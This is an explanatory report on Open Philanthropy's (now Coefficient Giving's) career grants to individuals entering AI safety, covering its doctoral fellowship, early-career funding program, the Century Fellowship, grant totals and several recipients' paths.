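# Open Philanthropy's career grants to individuals entering AI safety

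## Why a foundation pays individuals to change careers

Since 2018, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given money directly to people who want to work on AI safety. The grants pay for degrees, months of private study, research outside any institution, and the time between leaving one career and starting another. The same program supports people who want to work on engineered pathogens and other global catastrophic risks, which Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines as risks of severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale. Most of the published figures therefore cover more than AI.

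AI safety work is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model will help with dangerous requests or working out what goes on inside a neural network (interpretability). The rest concerns laws, standards and the conduct of companies and governments. Employers include nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research, data groups such as Epoch AI, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, universities, and the companies that build the models. The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them technical, up from about 400 in 2022. In a field that size, even a hundred newcomers are a noticeable addition, which helps explain why a large funder would support people individually.

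### The funder and its money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but its money still came mainly from Good Ventures. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes its employees as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and by November 2025 the organization had helped them give more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors now contribute more than they used to. *2025 Letter from the CEO*, by chief executive Alexander Berger (2026), reports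 that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors and roughly four-fifths from Tuna and Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy announced its new name on 18 November 2025, partly because many outsiders thought it and Good Ventures were the same organization, and partly because it wanted to recruit more donors. It turned its programs into funds that others can pay into, and kept its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures.

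The funder's new name drops the word "Open", which had stood partly for an unusual habit of disclosure. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. They stopped as the organization grew, and each fund now shows its own featured grants where there used to be one central database. For career grants, the funder publishes program pages, some totals and a few recipient profiles that it chose. Outsiders can therefore learn what it intends to fund much more easily than what the grants achieved.

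Open Philanthropy's career grants are small compared with its fast-growing AI funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives a total of $6,759,767 for grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024, including those for biosecurity and other risks. That three-year total is about 4 percent of what the funder committed to AI work in 2024 alone.

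### The team that makes the grants

The grants come from Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team (the "capacity building team"). In 2022 it was called the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. The team later dropped both terms from its name, but its aim stayed much the same. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, written in 2022 by the team's head, Claire Zabel, explains that other teams tried to make direct progress on reducing catastrophic risk, while hers worked to enlarge and support the pool of people able to do so.

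Zabel took over the area in early 2019 from a colleague who had worked on it part-time. The team committed about $17 million that year, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, by which time it had four members. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, as it stood in 2025, lists eight staff, more than 1,270 grants and over $440 million given. Eli Rose, who was on the four-person team, now directs the program. Career support now comes under the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which is listed with more than $400 million in total but only "250+" grants. Since the totals are similar, the newer, much lower count probably groups or leaves out a great many small awards, perhaps including grants to individuals.

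Paying individuals is only one of the team's methods of capacity building, by which Coefficient Giving means increasing society's ability to cope with the risks of advanced AI. Organizations carry out most of the usual methods, such as training and mentorship programs, events, local groups, magazines, and podcasts.

### How a grant to a person differs from a grant to an organization

An organization that receives a grant already has managers, a payroll and a history. An older Open Philanthropy guide for applicants said that a staff member usually talks to the prospective grantee, asks for documents, consults other people and writes up the case for the grant. If the work goes well, the organization applies again, and the funder can judge the new request by what the last grant produced. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for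 Epoch AI, more than double its support over the previous four years.

A person asking for six months' living costs offers much less to go on. The current application to the career program consists mainly of a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and academic transcripts. The applicant writes the plan, and if the funder approves it, the applicant carries it out. Usually there is one award for one plan. Someone whose plan changes into something new has to apply again, as the Kenyan-trained lawyer Cecil Abungu did

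 when a grant from early 2020 for a year of research on AI governance gave way, in late 2021, to a second one for a doctorate at Cambridge. The rule is not rigid, since another recipient swapped self-study for an internship partway through with the funder's support.

The grants do not make recipients employees of the foundation. Open Philanthropy classed its awards as scholarships, and its policy on changes to grants has separate guidelines for "educational" scholarships, which cover graduate study, and "research" scholarships, which cover the program's other awards. BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, runs a similar scheme. Its *Career Transition Grants* describes the money as neither a salary nor a contract for services, with no employment relationship between the two sides.

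A grant recipient has no line manager to assign tasks and no colleagues to notice when a project stalls. The conditions on the program page concern money and enrollment. Recipients must report other income, students must report changes in their enrollment, and the funder may then alter the amount or period of the grant. This lack of oversight matters more for someone reading papers at home than for a doctoral student, who has an adviser, or an intern, who has a host.

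### Four uses of the money

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* has a long list of activities, from law school to online courses and professional certificates. Most of them fall under four headings, here with an example of each from the same page:

- Graduate study: a final-year undergraduate wants to take a master's degree or PhD in machine learning in order to do technical safety research.
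- Upskilling, meaning study that makes a person employable in a new field: a recent physics PhD spends six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and interpretability projects.
- Independent research, done without an employer, supervisor or host institution: a professor in a technical field takes a one-year sabbatical to explore ways of contributing to AI safety or governance.
- A job search or career switch: an experienced management consultant spends three months looking into ways to use existing skills against catastrophic risks, and applying for jobs.

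Independent research fits least well. The page mentions "independent study" and postdocs, and the professor on sabbatical can still return to a university. The physicist's interpretability projects are arguably closer to research than to study, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when Open Philanthropy paid for both a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation for it. Souly later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology startup, received three to six months of living costs to move into technical AI safety, and planned to work through introductory research projects. Cai instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built a test of how well AI agents can use protein-design tools, and now works there full-time.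 Although Cai didn't follow the original plan, this is close to the best outcome for a career grant, because the plan was only a means of getting the person into the work.

### The argument that people are the bottleneck

The case for these grants starts from the claim that suitable people are scarce. In 2022 Zabel wrote that a "dearth of aligned people who are good fits" held back most of the relevant projects, where "aligned" means sharing the funder's concern for the long-term future. In its 2026 account of its AI work, Coefficient Giving likewise said that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge*, a plan for selective career grants, identifies the bottleneck as getting the right people to commit fully, rather than a lack of ideas or funding.

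If AI safety organizations cannot find enough qualified staff, giving them more money will not help much. Some of the people they need are presumably working elsewhere, in software companies or physics departments, and would move if they could. But employers want evidence of ability in the new field, and getting it takes months without pay or a degree with tuition to pay. Some people can cover this from savings. A grant that is small by a foundation's standards can cover it for the rest, and the benefit is large if the recipient goes on to do decades of useful work.

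Coefficient Giving's general case for funding AI safety partly explains why a philanthropist would need to pay for career changes. It argues that private competition produces too little safety work because companies profit quickly from more capable systems, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. The same reasoning extends to training, since a safety organization that pays to retrain an engineer bears the whole cost, and the engineer may then take a job somewhere else.

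Saying that the field is short of people is imprecise. Zabel noted in the same 2022 post that organizations competed hard for the most promising candidates and that there were still many more applicants than jobs. Both can be true if the shortage is of people who meet a certain standard. The complaint came up again in 2026 in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting staff for Coefficient Giving. One commenter objected that organizations plead for people, then reject nearly all of the thousands of very capable applicants. The author replied that generalist jobs often suited recent graduates and named four such hires. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

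That exchange was about grantmakers, and a funder can be short of staff without the field being short of researchers. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, also calls people the "biggest constraint", and it too means the funder's own employees. Still, the objection applies to researchers as well. A career grant relieves the shortage if it frees someone who already meets the standard, or brings someone up to it. If it pays for six months of study and the recipient still isn't hired, the field has gained very little and the recipient has lost half a year. The claim of scarcity is plausible, especially for experienced researchers, but neither Zabel nor Coefficient Giving backed it with a count of unfilled posts, and everyone quoted here in support of it runs programs that depend on its being true.

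Zabel did not think the grants were especially cost-effective. The team expected less impact per dollar from funding individuals than from, say, paying for careers advisers, but accepted this because the grants took little staff time.

The value of a grant also depends on what would have happened without it, which funders call the counterfactual. Cai estimates that the move into AI safety would have come several months later without the money. Abungu would probably have had to take other work to finance the PhD. The grant did not determine whether the person entered the field in either account. If Cai's estimate is right, the grant bought several months of earlier work, which may well be worth the money but is much less than a whole career. The funder also chose to feature these recipients, so they are more likely to show the program at its best than at its average.

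The argument therefore leaves three questions to check against the record of actual grants. The first is who gets them, and in particular whether they go to people who could do the work but could not afford to change careers, or mostly to people with strong degrees and other offers. The second is whether the money changes which career recipients enter, when they start, or only how comfortable they are during the move. The third is what recipients do when they have a plan and a budget but no manager for several months.

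## 2018 to 2021: scholarships, doctoral fellowships and the first early-career grants

Open Philanthropy's first grants to individuals entering AI safety were small. In 2018 it committed about $159,000 over two years (roughly $40,000 per person per year) to two AI researchers who were taking degrees, to cover tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. It described the grants as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers".

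Open Philanthropy also funded training much shorter than a degree. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a $150,000 grant in June 2018 to that institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on AI risk, for a retraining project. MIRI planned to give programmers and other technical people stipends, structure and guidance for three to six months each while they considered moving into AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI believed stipends would make it easier for people who shared its aims to leave their jobs. Neither funder published the size of the stipends. At $40,000 a year, the grant would pay seven people for six months or fifteen for three.

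This was the same idea as the later upskilling grants, except that MIRI acted as an intermediary and chose the participants.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Most of the early money went to doctoral students through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which started in May 2018 and was open to full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning in any country. *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (UCSB GradPost, 2020) lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees, from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) states that support might continue after the fifth year, and that students who already had funding were welcome to apply if the mission and community appealed to them.

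Open Philanthropy chose fellows without regard to financial need. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of research. It gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. It also wanted them to know each other, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, on the 2018 class, mentions plans for gatherings once or twice a year.

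There were five classes of fellows. The table follows Open Philanthropy's records except for 2021. Open Philanthropy's record for that year lists four fellows and $1,000,000 but profiles five people, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists five fellows and $1,300,000. The $300,000 difference is about the cost of one more fellow, so the lower figures probably omit someone.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated total | Average per fellow | Record |
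|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | 11 | no figure | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | Open Philanthropy |

In total, Open Philanthropy funded 41 fellows for about $9 million. About one applicant in 26 succeeded in 2018, and about one in 80 in 2021. The stipend and research money alone come to $250,000 over five years, so a class that averaged much less per fellow must have included students already partway through their degrees. Adam Gleave, a 2022 fellow, was in the fifth year of a PhD at the time of the award. Open Philanthropy also paid only half the cost of five of the 2022 fellowships, and the Future of Life Institute,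 another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, paid the rest.

It is doubtful that this money brought people into AI safety, at least in the early classes. When someone in an online discussion described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program, replied that mostly they were not. The fellows' profiles support her view. The 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had created the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, who worked on statistical tools for machine learning. Felix Berkenkamp, who wanted robots to learn without breaking physical limits, was closer to safety. By 2022 the emphasis had changed, and seven of the eleven profiles refer to alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want.

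Fellows were usually already at strong universities and on the way to careers in machine learning, with or without Open Philanthropy. The fellowship could change what they researched or introduce them to people who worried about the same risks. Those effects may be large for a good researcher, but they are hard to see from outside. The class pages describe what fellows were working on when they won the award, which is far too little for a before-and-after comparison.

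Open Philanthropy lists no class after 2022 and gives no reason for stopping. One possible explanation is that other programs had made the fellowship redundant. By then, the funder's own early-career grants could pay for a PhD in machine learning, and the Future of Life Institute had a doctoral fellowship. The institute's *PhD Fellows* gives almost the same terms as Open Philanthropy's fellowship, with a $40,000 stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, $10,000 for research expenses and five years of tuition and fees. The institute has since paused its program to reconsider its direction.

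### The 2020 program and its first rules

Open Philanthropy launched its early-career funding program, which later became career development and transition funding, in 2020. *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* originally offered support "primarily in the form of funding for graduate study", and for other one-off activities that build career capital, meaning skills, credentials and contacts that make later work possible.

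The new program's subject was improving the long-term future, which is wider than AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, defined this as positively affecting the course of civilization over millions of years or longer. Reducing the risk of human extinction counted, and in principle so did other work. Two narrower schemes covered AI policy and biosecurity at about the same time. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records $593,540 in March 2020 for people exploring work in AI policy, and Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* records $1,357,237 for 2019 and 2020. The new program asked people who qualified for the biosecurity scheme to apply there instead.

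The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller fund that also pays individuals to retrain or do research, wrote in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) that they would keep concentrating on individuals and small projects, partly because large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy were less active there.

When Open Philanthropy reopened applications to its program for graduate students in 2021, it set a deadline of 21 January 2022. A commenter pointed out that economics departments announce their decisions, along with any funding, in February and March, so their applicants would learn whether they needed the grant only after the deadline. A staff member replied that many candidates apply at the last minute and that prospective students usually have to accept offers by mid-April, so a mid-March deadline would have left about four weeks to process applications during an already busy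 period. The staff member suggested that students who missed the deadline try the LTFF.

The funder then moved the deadline to June 2022 and later dropped it altogether. The change helped the funder as well as applicants, because a foundation that wants to give money only where it makes a difference needs to know what else a student has been offered, and nobody knows that in January.

### The case for paying for degrees

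Open Philanthropy has said little publicly about why it considers degrees worth funding. *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition funding program*, which announced the program's later name, says that graduate study was the original focus, that staff had not changed their views about its impact, and that they expected it to remain a large fraction of the grants. It gives no figures for that impact. The reasoning has to be inferred mostly from the program's rules and from the recipients.

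The program asks applicants to explain how the activity will help them into a career where they could reduce catastrophic risks. This is simple for some careers. One of the program's examples is a person who wants a law degree or a master's in public policy to work in government, and six months of private reading would be a poor substitute for either. The credential matters less in machine learning, since some employers will hire on demonstrated work, but a university is a good place to produce that work.

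Coefficient Giving reports that Alexandra Souly, while a master's student at University College London, worked with PhD students on how several AI systems learn to cooperate, and co-wrote a workshop paper. Souly then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and co-wrote StrongREJECT there, a widely used test of whether attempts to get around a language model's safeguards succeed. A job at the UK AI Security Institute followed. The degree took one year, and its main value was probably the collaborators and the internship it led to. It is impossible to tell from one successful case whether Souly could have found them without it.

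Degrees also solve some of a grantmaker's problems. A university has already examined the applicant's record before the funder pays, and the course provides teachers, deadlines and examinations. The student earns a qualification that employers outside AI safety recognize, so it is easier to leave the field later. But degrees are slow and expensive, and a doctorate can commit the funder to one person for years. The fuller argument against funding degrees came only in 2025 and 2026.

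Master's students more often pay for themselves than doctoral students in the sciences do, so a grant can determine whether they study at all. Doctoral students in the sciences often receive tuition and a stipend from their department, so a grant more often goes to someone who would get the degree anyway and replaces money that comes with conditions.

The program funds people who cannot find enough money elsewhere and people whose other funding "imposes significant restrictions or requirements on them". For graduate study, the examples are teaching requirements and restrictions on research focus. A doctoral student who earns a stipend by teaching may spend ten or twenty hours a week on classes and marking. Another might depend on an adviser's grant for, say, medical imaging, and be able to study AI alignment only in the evenings. An outside grant gives both students more time for research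 and also lets the second choose the topic.

Paying for this freedom makes sense if the student would use it for safety research. But applicants can claim restrictions more easily than a lack of money, since almost all doctoral funding comes with some conditions. The funder has to judge how much each restriction matters, and it warns that it may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support. The AI Fellowship had no such test and accepted applications from students who already had funding.

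### What the totals include

Open Philanthropy recorded the program's first awards as combined totals. Two entries titled *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* list $1,766,373 over two years for February 2021 and $4,830,145 over two years for February 2022, about 2.7 times as much. A third, undated entry lists $719,034 for early-career people pursuing work and study related to effective altruism. The three entries total about $7.3 million.

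The funder calls the totals approximate because of future tuition costs and exchange rates. The grants promise money for more than one year, and in that time a university can raise its fees and the pound can rise or fall against the dollars the foundation holds. A £30,000 fee came to about $40,500 in February 2022, when a pound was worth roughly $1.35, and to about $33,000 at the end of that September, when it was worth roughly $1.10.

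Published totals differ between versions and sources. Open Philanthropy earlier listed its 2022 total as $4,877,344, and Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists $4,783,000. These two figures and the current total are within about 2 percent of one another. The gap is larger for the AI Fellowship's first class, which Good Ventures lists at $1,135,000 and Open Philanthropy now lists at $1,245,000. In the 2020 AI policy round, Open Philanthropy had offered money to a few applicants who were still waiting to hear from graduate schools, so it could not publish a final total until they decided.

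An error of 2 percent, or even 10, matters little for most purposes. The bigger problem is that the early-career totals don't include the number of recipients or a breakdown by subject. If every award had been $50,000 a year, the amount of an AI fellow's stipend and research money, the 2021 total would have funded about 17 people for two years and the 2022 total about 48. Those numbers would be lower if the awards also covered tuition, and higher if the grants were smaller or shorter. A few dozen people is a reasonable guess for 2022, but there is no way to tell how many of them went into AI safety.

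### Cecil Abungu's two grants

The best-documented recipient from these years is Cecil Abungu, whose two grants paid for different things. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, he earned his first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's in law at Harvard. His field was constitutional law. In early 2020 he received a grant to spend a year moving into AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and policies should deal with advanced AI.

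Coefficient Giving counts this as an award from the career program, which was just starting. It may instead have come from the AI policy round of March 2020, whose purpose it fits very well. Either way, it did not pay for a degree, so even the earliest grants were more varied than the program's stated focus on graduate study.

Abungu spent six months at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), and six months with a team working on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He read widely, watched lectures, and attended research seminars, where he also presented his own work. The grant funded the year, and the two hosts gave him colleagues in the field and an audience for his early ideas. LawAI still lists him as a research affiliate, as does CSER's page *Cecil Abungu*.

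The second grant, in late 2021, supported his PhD at Cambridge on law and AI. Without it, he would probably have taken other work to finance the degree, which suggests that he would have done the PhD anyway, but more slowly or with less attention. He used some of the time this freed to run the ILINA Program, which trains people in Africa for research and policy work on AI governance. Coefficient Giving says the grant was crucial in letting him do both.

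Open Philanthropy also gave Abungu $294,000, in a separate award, to organize a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for current and recent undergraduates from across English-speaking Africa. The fellowship was probably the beginning of ILINA or a part of it. The award was a project grant, nearly twice the amount that the two scholarship holders of 2018 had shared.

Abungu's research since then has covered who should be liable for harm caused by highly capable AI, and what part developing countries should play in governing it. The first grant seems to have done more to lead him to this work, because he was a constitutional lawyer with no record in the field and it let him spend a year among people who had one. He has not said what he would have done without that grant. He has said what he would have done without the doctoral grant, and his answer suggests that the money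 gave him time, some of which he spent bringing other people into the field.

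## 2022 to 2023: abundant money and the Century Fellowship

In early 2022 the team that made Open Philanthropy's career grants had four staff members and plenty of money to give away. Its yearly commitments had more than tripled since 2019, to $60 million in 2021, and Zabel reported that it had committed more than $65 million in the first months of 2022. A few unusually large grants accounted for part of that, and other organizations would hand out some of the money in smaller amounts. If the four staff members each worked about 2,000 hours in 2021, they committed roughly $7,500 per hour of work.

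Zabel concluded that the time of people who shared the funder's aims had become scarcer than money. In most cases, the team began to put what she called "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness, so it would spend more money if this saved enough time.

### Impact per hour

The reasoning starts from the funding bar, the lowest expected value at which a funder will make a grant. Donors sympathetic to effective altruism had far more money in 2022 than a few years earlier, partly because the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had set up their own foundation. With more to spend, funders could lower the bar. Most requests to Zabel's team then cleared it comfortably, so a more thorough investigation would rarely have changed the decision.

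Requests close to the bar take the longest to decide, but Zabel pointed out that those decisions usually matter least, because a grant near the bar is about as good as whatever else the money would fund. Staff also learned much less from evaluating an organization for the fifth time than for the first. The team's own research, some of it unpublished, suggested that earlier grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. So Zabel shifted time from evaluating requests to creating programs people could apply to, including the early-career grants.

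She compared these grants with the work of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice and that Open Philanthropy also funded. Both try to get people into more useful careers. In her account, one career change needs roughly these inputs:

| Input | Career advising | Scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money | a moderate amount | a lot |
| Open Philanthropy's staff time | a little | a moderate amount |
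| Advisers' time | a lot | none |

Advising can rank above scholarships per dollar but below them per hour of staff time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one career change takes $20,000 and 100 hours of skilled staff time through advising, and $60,000 and 20 hours through a scholarship. A million dollars then produces 50 career changes through advising and about 17 through scholarships, while a thousand hours produces 10 through advising and 50 through scholarships. The scholarship costs $40,000 more and saves 80 hours, so it is the better choice if an hour of skilled staff time is worth more than $500. Zabel wanted a conversion rate between time and dollars but did not have one she trusted. She focused on saving hours because she thought they were usually the tighter limit.

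Zabel briefly explained that scholarships do less per dollar because they use money directly, without much skilled labor in between. An adviser's salary pays for conversations with many people, and those who then change course mostly find their own funding. A scholarship has to cover months of rent and food, and sometimes tuition, for every recipient, including those who would have made the same move unaided. Zabel made an exception for people already deeply involved in effective altruism. Supporting them could be excellent value on both measures, but their number was limited.

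A reader asked whether the team was now paying for scholarships that it would have rejected as not cost-effective enough. Zabel said it mostly was not. At least many of them would have met the standard anyway, because 80,000 Hours could not absorb much more money and any further funding had to go elsewhere. The new measure mainly affected what the staff chose to work on.

Zabel's comparison leaves out the recipient's time. Six months of full-time study is about 1,000 hours, many times what a grantmaker spends on the application. Omitting those hours is reasonable if the study leads to a job in the field, but neither measure includes the loss to a recipient who gives up a good position and doesn't find another.

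Zabel was mostly satisfied with the team's record. Across all its grants, she thought those with "meh" results far outnumbered the good opportunities it had turned down. Grants that had done real harm were rare, about as common as big missed chances. A funder with more money than time would expect many mediocre grants, since it can afford to lose the money.

### What the Century Fellowship offered

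The Century Fellowship took this approach further than any of the team's other programs for individuals. It gave a small number of people two years of support and left them to decide what to do with it. Bergal and Zabel announced it in August 2022 together with a sister program, the University Organizer Fellowship. Asya Bergal had joined the team the year before. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship* lists the following funding:

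| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Living costs | from $100,000 a year |
| Personal development and productivity | $10,000 a year |
| Health insurance, for fellows in the United States | $14,050 a year |
| Travel to conferences and workshops | no fixed amount |
| Seed funding for a new company or nonprofit | no fixed amount, with pay for up to five full-time collaborators |
| Expenses of a student group | $100,000 a year, with more on request |

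The base funding was two and a half times the $40,000 stipend of the Open Phil AI Fellowship for doctoral students. The $14,050 for health insurance consisted of $10,000 for the insurance and $4,050 for the tax on the stipend. Fellows set their collaborators' pay, subject to the funder's approval. Any fellow supporting a university group in one of the funder's areas received the student-group money automatically.

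Fellows could also get legal and tax advice, help with setting up an organization, faster decisions on requests for more money, and introductions to other fellows, funders and founders. If there was room, they had at least a month in a large shared office with lunch and dinner provided. Fellows who did good work could have their fellowship renewed for two more years. The fellowship did not pay tuition, though the early-career program did. Open Philanthropy could not sponsor visas.

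Fellows could keep a job or take a new one during the fellowship, but the funder then paid only the difference between their earnings and $100,000. A fellow earning $20,000 elsewhere would receive $80,000, and one earning $100,000 or more would receive nothing. The funder also would not pay for health insurance if an employer already did. These rules directed the money toward people without a salary, which in practice meant founders, organizers and independent researchers.

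Applicants did not need a plan. The form asked for academic background, experience, references and a sketch of ideas that committed the applicant to nothing, and it was acceptable to be broadly interested in AI risk and have a few things to look into. Those who got past the first screening might have to send more information or talk to a member of staff. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would mainly evaluate the candidate, and that it expected plans to "change a lot". It used four criteria:

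- Career stage: the person was early in a career or had recently changed direction, and would benefit especially from support and flexibility.
- Commitment: the person wanted to spend a career on problems that affect the long-term future.
- Aptitude: past work, or an exceptional application, gave strong signs of the skills needed for the kind of work in question.
- Ambition: the person hoped to have a large effect on the world and planned accordingly.

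The funder's examples of possible projects for fellows included a research agenda on hard technical problems in deep learning, a publishing company for books on important topics, and an international contest for tools that trace where a biological agent was engineered. Such proposals would be very hard to rank against each other, which is one practical reason for judging the person.

A reader of Zabel's account had worried that grantmakers who spend less time on each decision would rely more on names and reputations, and that unknown applicants would lose out. Zabel agreed that the team should watch for this closely. The fellowship increased the risk because evaluators had no project to examine and had to depend on references and past achievements.

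Bergal and Zabel also explained that they wanted to pay well because they hoped to make community building, the work of drawing people into these fields and supporting them, a compelling career. In surveys of people working on the projects that the team valued most, many gave a university group substantial credit for their path. Strong organizers were talented and had more prestigious and secure options, and several promising ones had reportedly lost interest when they heard what the work paid. Zabel gave an example in which raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes a very strong group, instead of a median one, 5 percentage points more likely. She was fairly confident that this would be worth the money. At ten hours a week for thirty weeks, the raise costs $4,500, or about $90,000 for each additional very strong group.

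The 5 points were a supposition, and the post called the whole effort an experiment worth trying for a few years. Zabel's main worry was that generous pay would attract people who did not share the funder's goals. This matters more when results are hard to measure, because the funder then has to trust the person's motives. Such people might also leave abruptly for a better offer. The team had few staff to vet applicants, and she hoped that recent hiring would keep the number of mistakes low.

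### The rule for leaving early

Fellows could leave at any time if they lost interest in the goals of the fellowship. The funder would then ask for part of the year's money back, according to this formula:

yearly funding × (months worked that year + 3) / 12

For a fellow on $100,000 who leaves after five months, the formula gives 8/12 of $100,000, or $66,667. Open Philanthropy calls this the amount the fellow should return, but in the next sentence it says it will pay for three additional months after the fellow leaves, which contradicts this. With three extra months, the fellow would keep eight months' money, $66,667, and return $33,333. Returning $66,667 would leave the fellow with only $33,333, which is four months' money for five months' work.

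The funder almost certainly meant the second reading. Under the first, fellows would owe more the longer they had worked. A fellow leaving after nine months would return the whole year's funding, and one leaving after ten would owe $108,333, more than the year's grant. The formula gives the amount the fellow keeps. The amount to return should be yearly funding × (9 − months worked) / 12, and nothing from the ninth month on. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, the same text under the funder's new name, still contains the error.

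The rule, as intended, was generous. It gave people who had lost interest three months to find something else and let them keep that year's health and productivity money. This reduced the temptation to stay for the pay, which was part of Zabel's worry about high salaries.

### The eight fellows of 2022

Open Philanthropy named eight fellows in its first cohort and put the cost at $1,889,027 over two years. That sum excludes Ashley Lin's fellowship, which the Atlas Fellowship paid for. Lin had co-founded Atlas, a scholarship and summer program for talented high school students. Good Ventures records a $5 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Atlas, so Open Philanthropy may have indirectly paid for part of Lin's fellowship.

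The other seven cost about $270,000 each. Two years on the basic terms come to $248,100 for a fellow in the United States, which leaves little for anything else. Either the fellows hired hardly any collaborators, or the funder recorded the money for collaborators separately.

Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Longtermism"* dates the award to June 2022 and gives a lower total, $1,630,927. The $258,100 difference equals the basic two-year package plus $10,000. Open Philanthropy revised its own figure in June 2023. The cohort probably gained a seventh paid fellow after the original award, although the funder does not explain the change.

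Most of the eight wanted to bring other people into the field. Lin worked on finding and training talented young people, especially in India and China. Isaac Dunn, who had taught in a secondary school for two years, was finishing a PhD in computer science and then planned to help build the movement concerned with humanity's future. Julia Karbing, who had run the effective altruism group in Oxford, was starting a team called the AI Safety Hub to do similar work for AI safety. Olivia Jimenez had organized workshops on AI alignment and a research contest with $25,000 in prizes. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a co-founder of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, was running university programs on AI safety and effective altruism around Boston.

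The remaining three were closer to research. Jack Ryan had just finished a mathematics degree and wanted to develop projects on the risks of advanced AI. Joshua Clymer was taking leave from a mathematics degree to do research with experienced mentors and decide on his next steps. Hjalmar Wijk had already worked on AI risk at two research organizations and begun a doctorate in computer science.

Wijk left his doctorate for METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. According to Open Philanthropy's profile, he leads METR's threat modeling, which identifies which AI abilities would be most dangerous so that the organization can test for them. The profile must date from after he won the fellowship, or at least after he changed his plans, since it omits his original proposal.

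Clymer's path fits the fellowship's design best, because he applied mainly to learn. METR's *Josh Clymer* lists him as a former member of its technical staff who also worked on threat modeling, and before that as a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. MATS's *Joshua Clymer*, a profile from a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists him at Redwood Research, where he works on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular AI system is safe. Testimony at a Senate hearing cited one of his papers on them. This is a striking result for someone who was an undergraduate when the funder chose him, but he had already decided to take time off from Columbia to work on AI safety and might have found another grant.

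Jeyapragasan and three co-founders started the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Their *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* presents it as a way to help students in the Boston area into AI safety careers, beginning with a winter course in machine learning. The funder then paid for the organization too. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists four grants of $1,170,000, $550,000, $387,741 and $78,000, some of them for the student groups at Harvard and MIT. The grants total about $2.2 million, more than the recorded cost of the whole cohort. Jeyapragasan has since moved to Movement Labs, where he works on ways to safeguard democracy.

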